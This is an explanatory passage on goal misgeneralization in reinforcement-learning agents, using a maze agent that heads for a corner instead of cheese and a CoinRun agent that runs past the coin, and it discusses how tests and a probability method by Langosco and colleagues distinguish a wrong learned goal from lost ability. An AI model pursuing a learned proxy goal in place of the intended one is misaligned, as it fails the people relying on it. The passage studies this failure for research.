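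Researchers trained an agent on many different mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level often ran past a coin placed earlier in the level. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent kept going right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it.

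Testing from random starting states would not have shown that the maze agent had learned to go to the upper right corner rather than to find the cheese. The cheese stays in that corner wherever the agent starts, so both goals lead to the same place, and the agent could pass from every square of every maze. The tester has to move the cheese to tell the two goals apart.

A start test can sometimes reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, if the real goal lies on the way to the wrong one. Suppose the goal in the five-by-five room is the middle square of the bottom row, and the agent trains from the bottom-left corner. If it has learned to head for the bottom-right corner, it crosses the goal on the way and scores perfectly. If it always moves down first and then right, it succeeds from 14 of the 24 possible starts. From the other ten, in the two right-hand columns, it misses the goal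 and stops in the corner.

All ten of the corner-seeking agent's failures end on the same square, which suggests that it learned the wrong goal. By contrast, the agent that learned only the bottom row of its room ends its 20 failures on five different squares. A shared destination isn't proof of a wrong goal, though, because the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires the agent to have the abilities it would need to reach the intended goal. The corner-seeking agent never moves left, so the tester would need other evidence that it can.

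Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a calculation. For each recorded path τ, they compare two probabilities. The first, p_agt(τ), averages over agents that try to reach some particular square. The second, p_dev(τ), averages over "devices", simple rules that respond only to the cell in front of them. A policy has a wrong goal if its reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

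They checked this on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths headed straight for the goal's old position after the goal had moved. Others started at a random square and wandered until they met the familiar route, imitating an agent that knows only one path. The method gave the first kind a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent and the second kind 0.067. An agent that walks to a wall and pushes against it would be harder to classify, because its behavior fits both "go to that square" and "always move up". The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

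The two failures can call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment. Better predictions would make the agent more competent, but if it is wrong about what is rewarding, they would also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The distinction is less clear for agents that set their own intermediate targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an agent must know its own abilities to judge whether a target is feasible, so improving that judgement reduces both kinds of failure.

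Random starts mainly address lost ability. If the goal stays in one corner throughout training, an agent that practises from every square can still learn to go to that corner from anywhere, whether or not the goal is there. Langosco and colleagues reduced this problem by varying the goal's position. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. In the maze, the agent improved as the region where the cheese could appear grew, but it kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.
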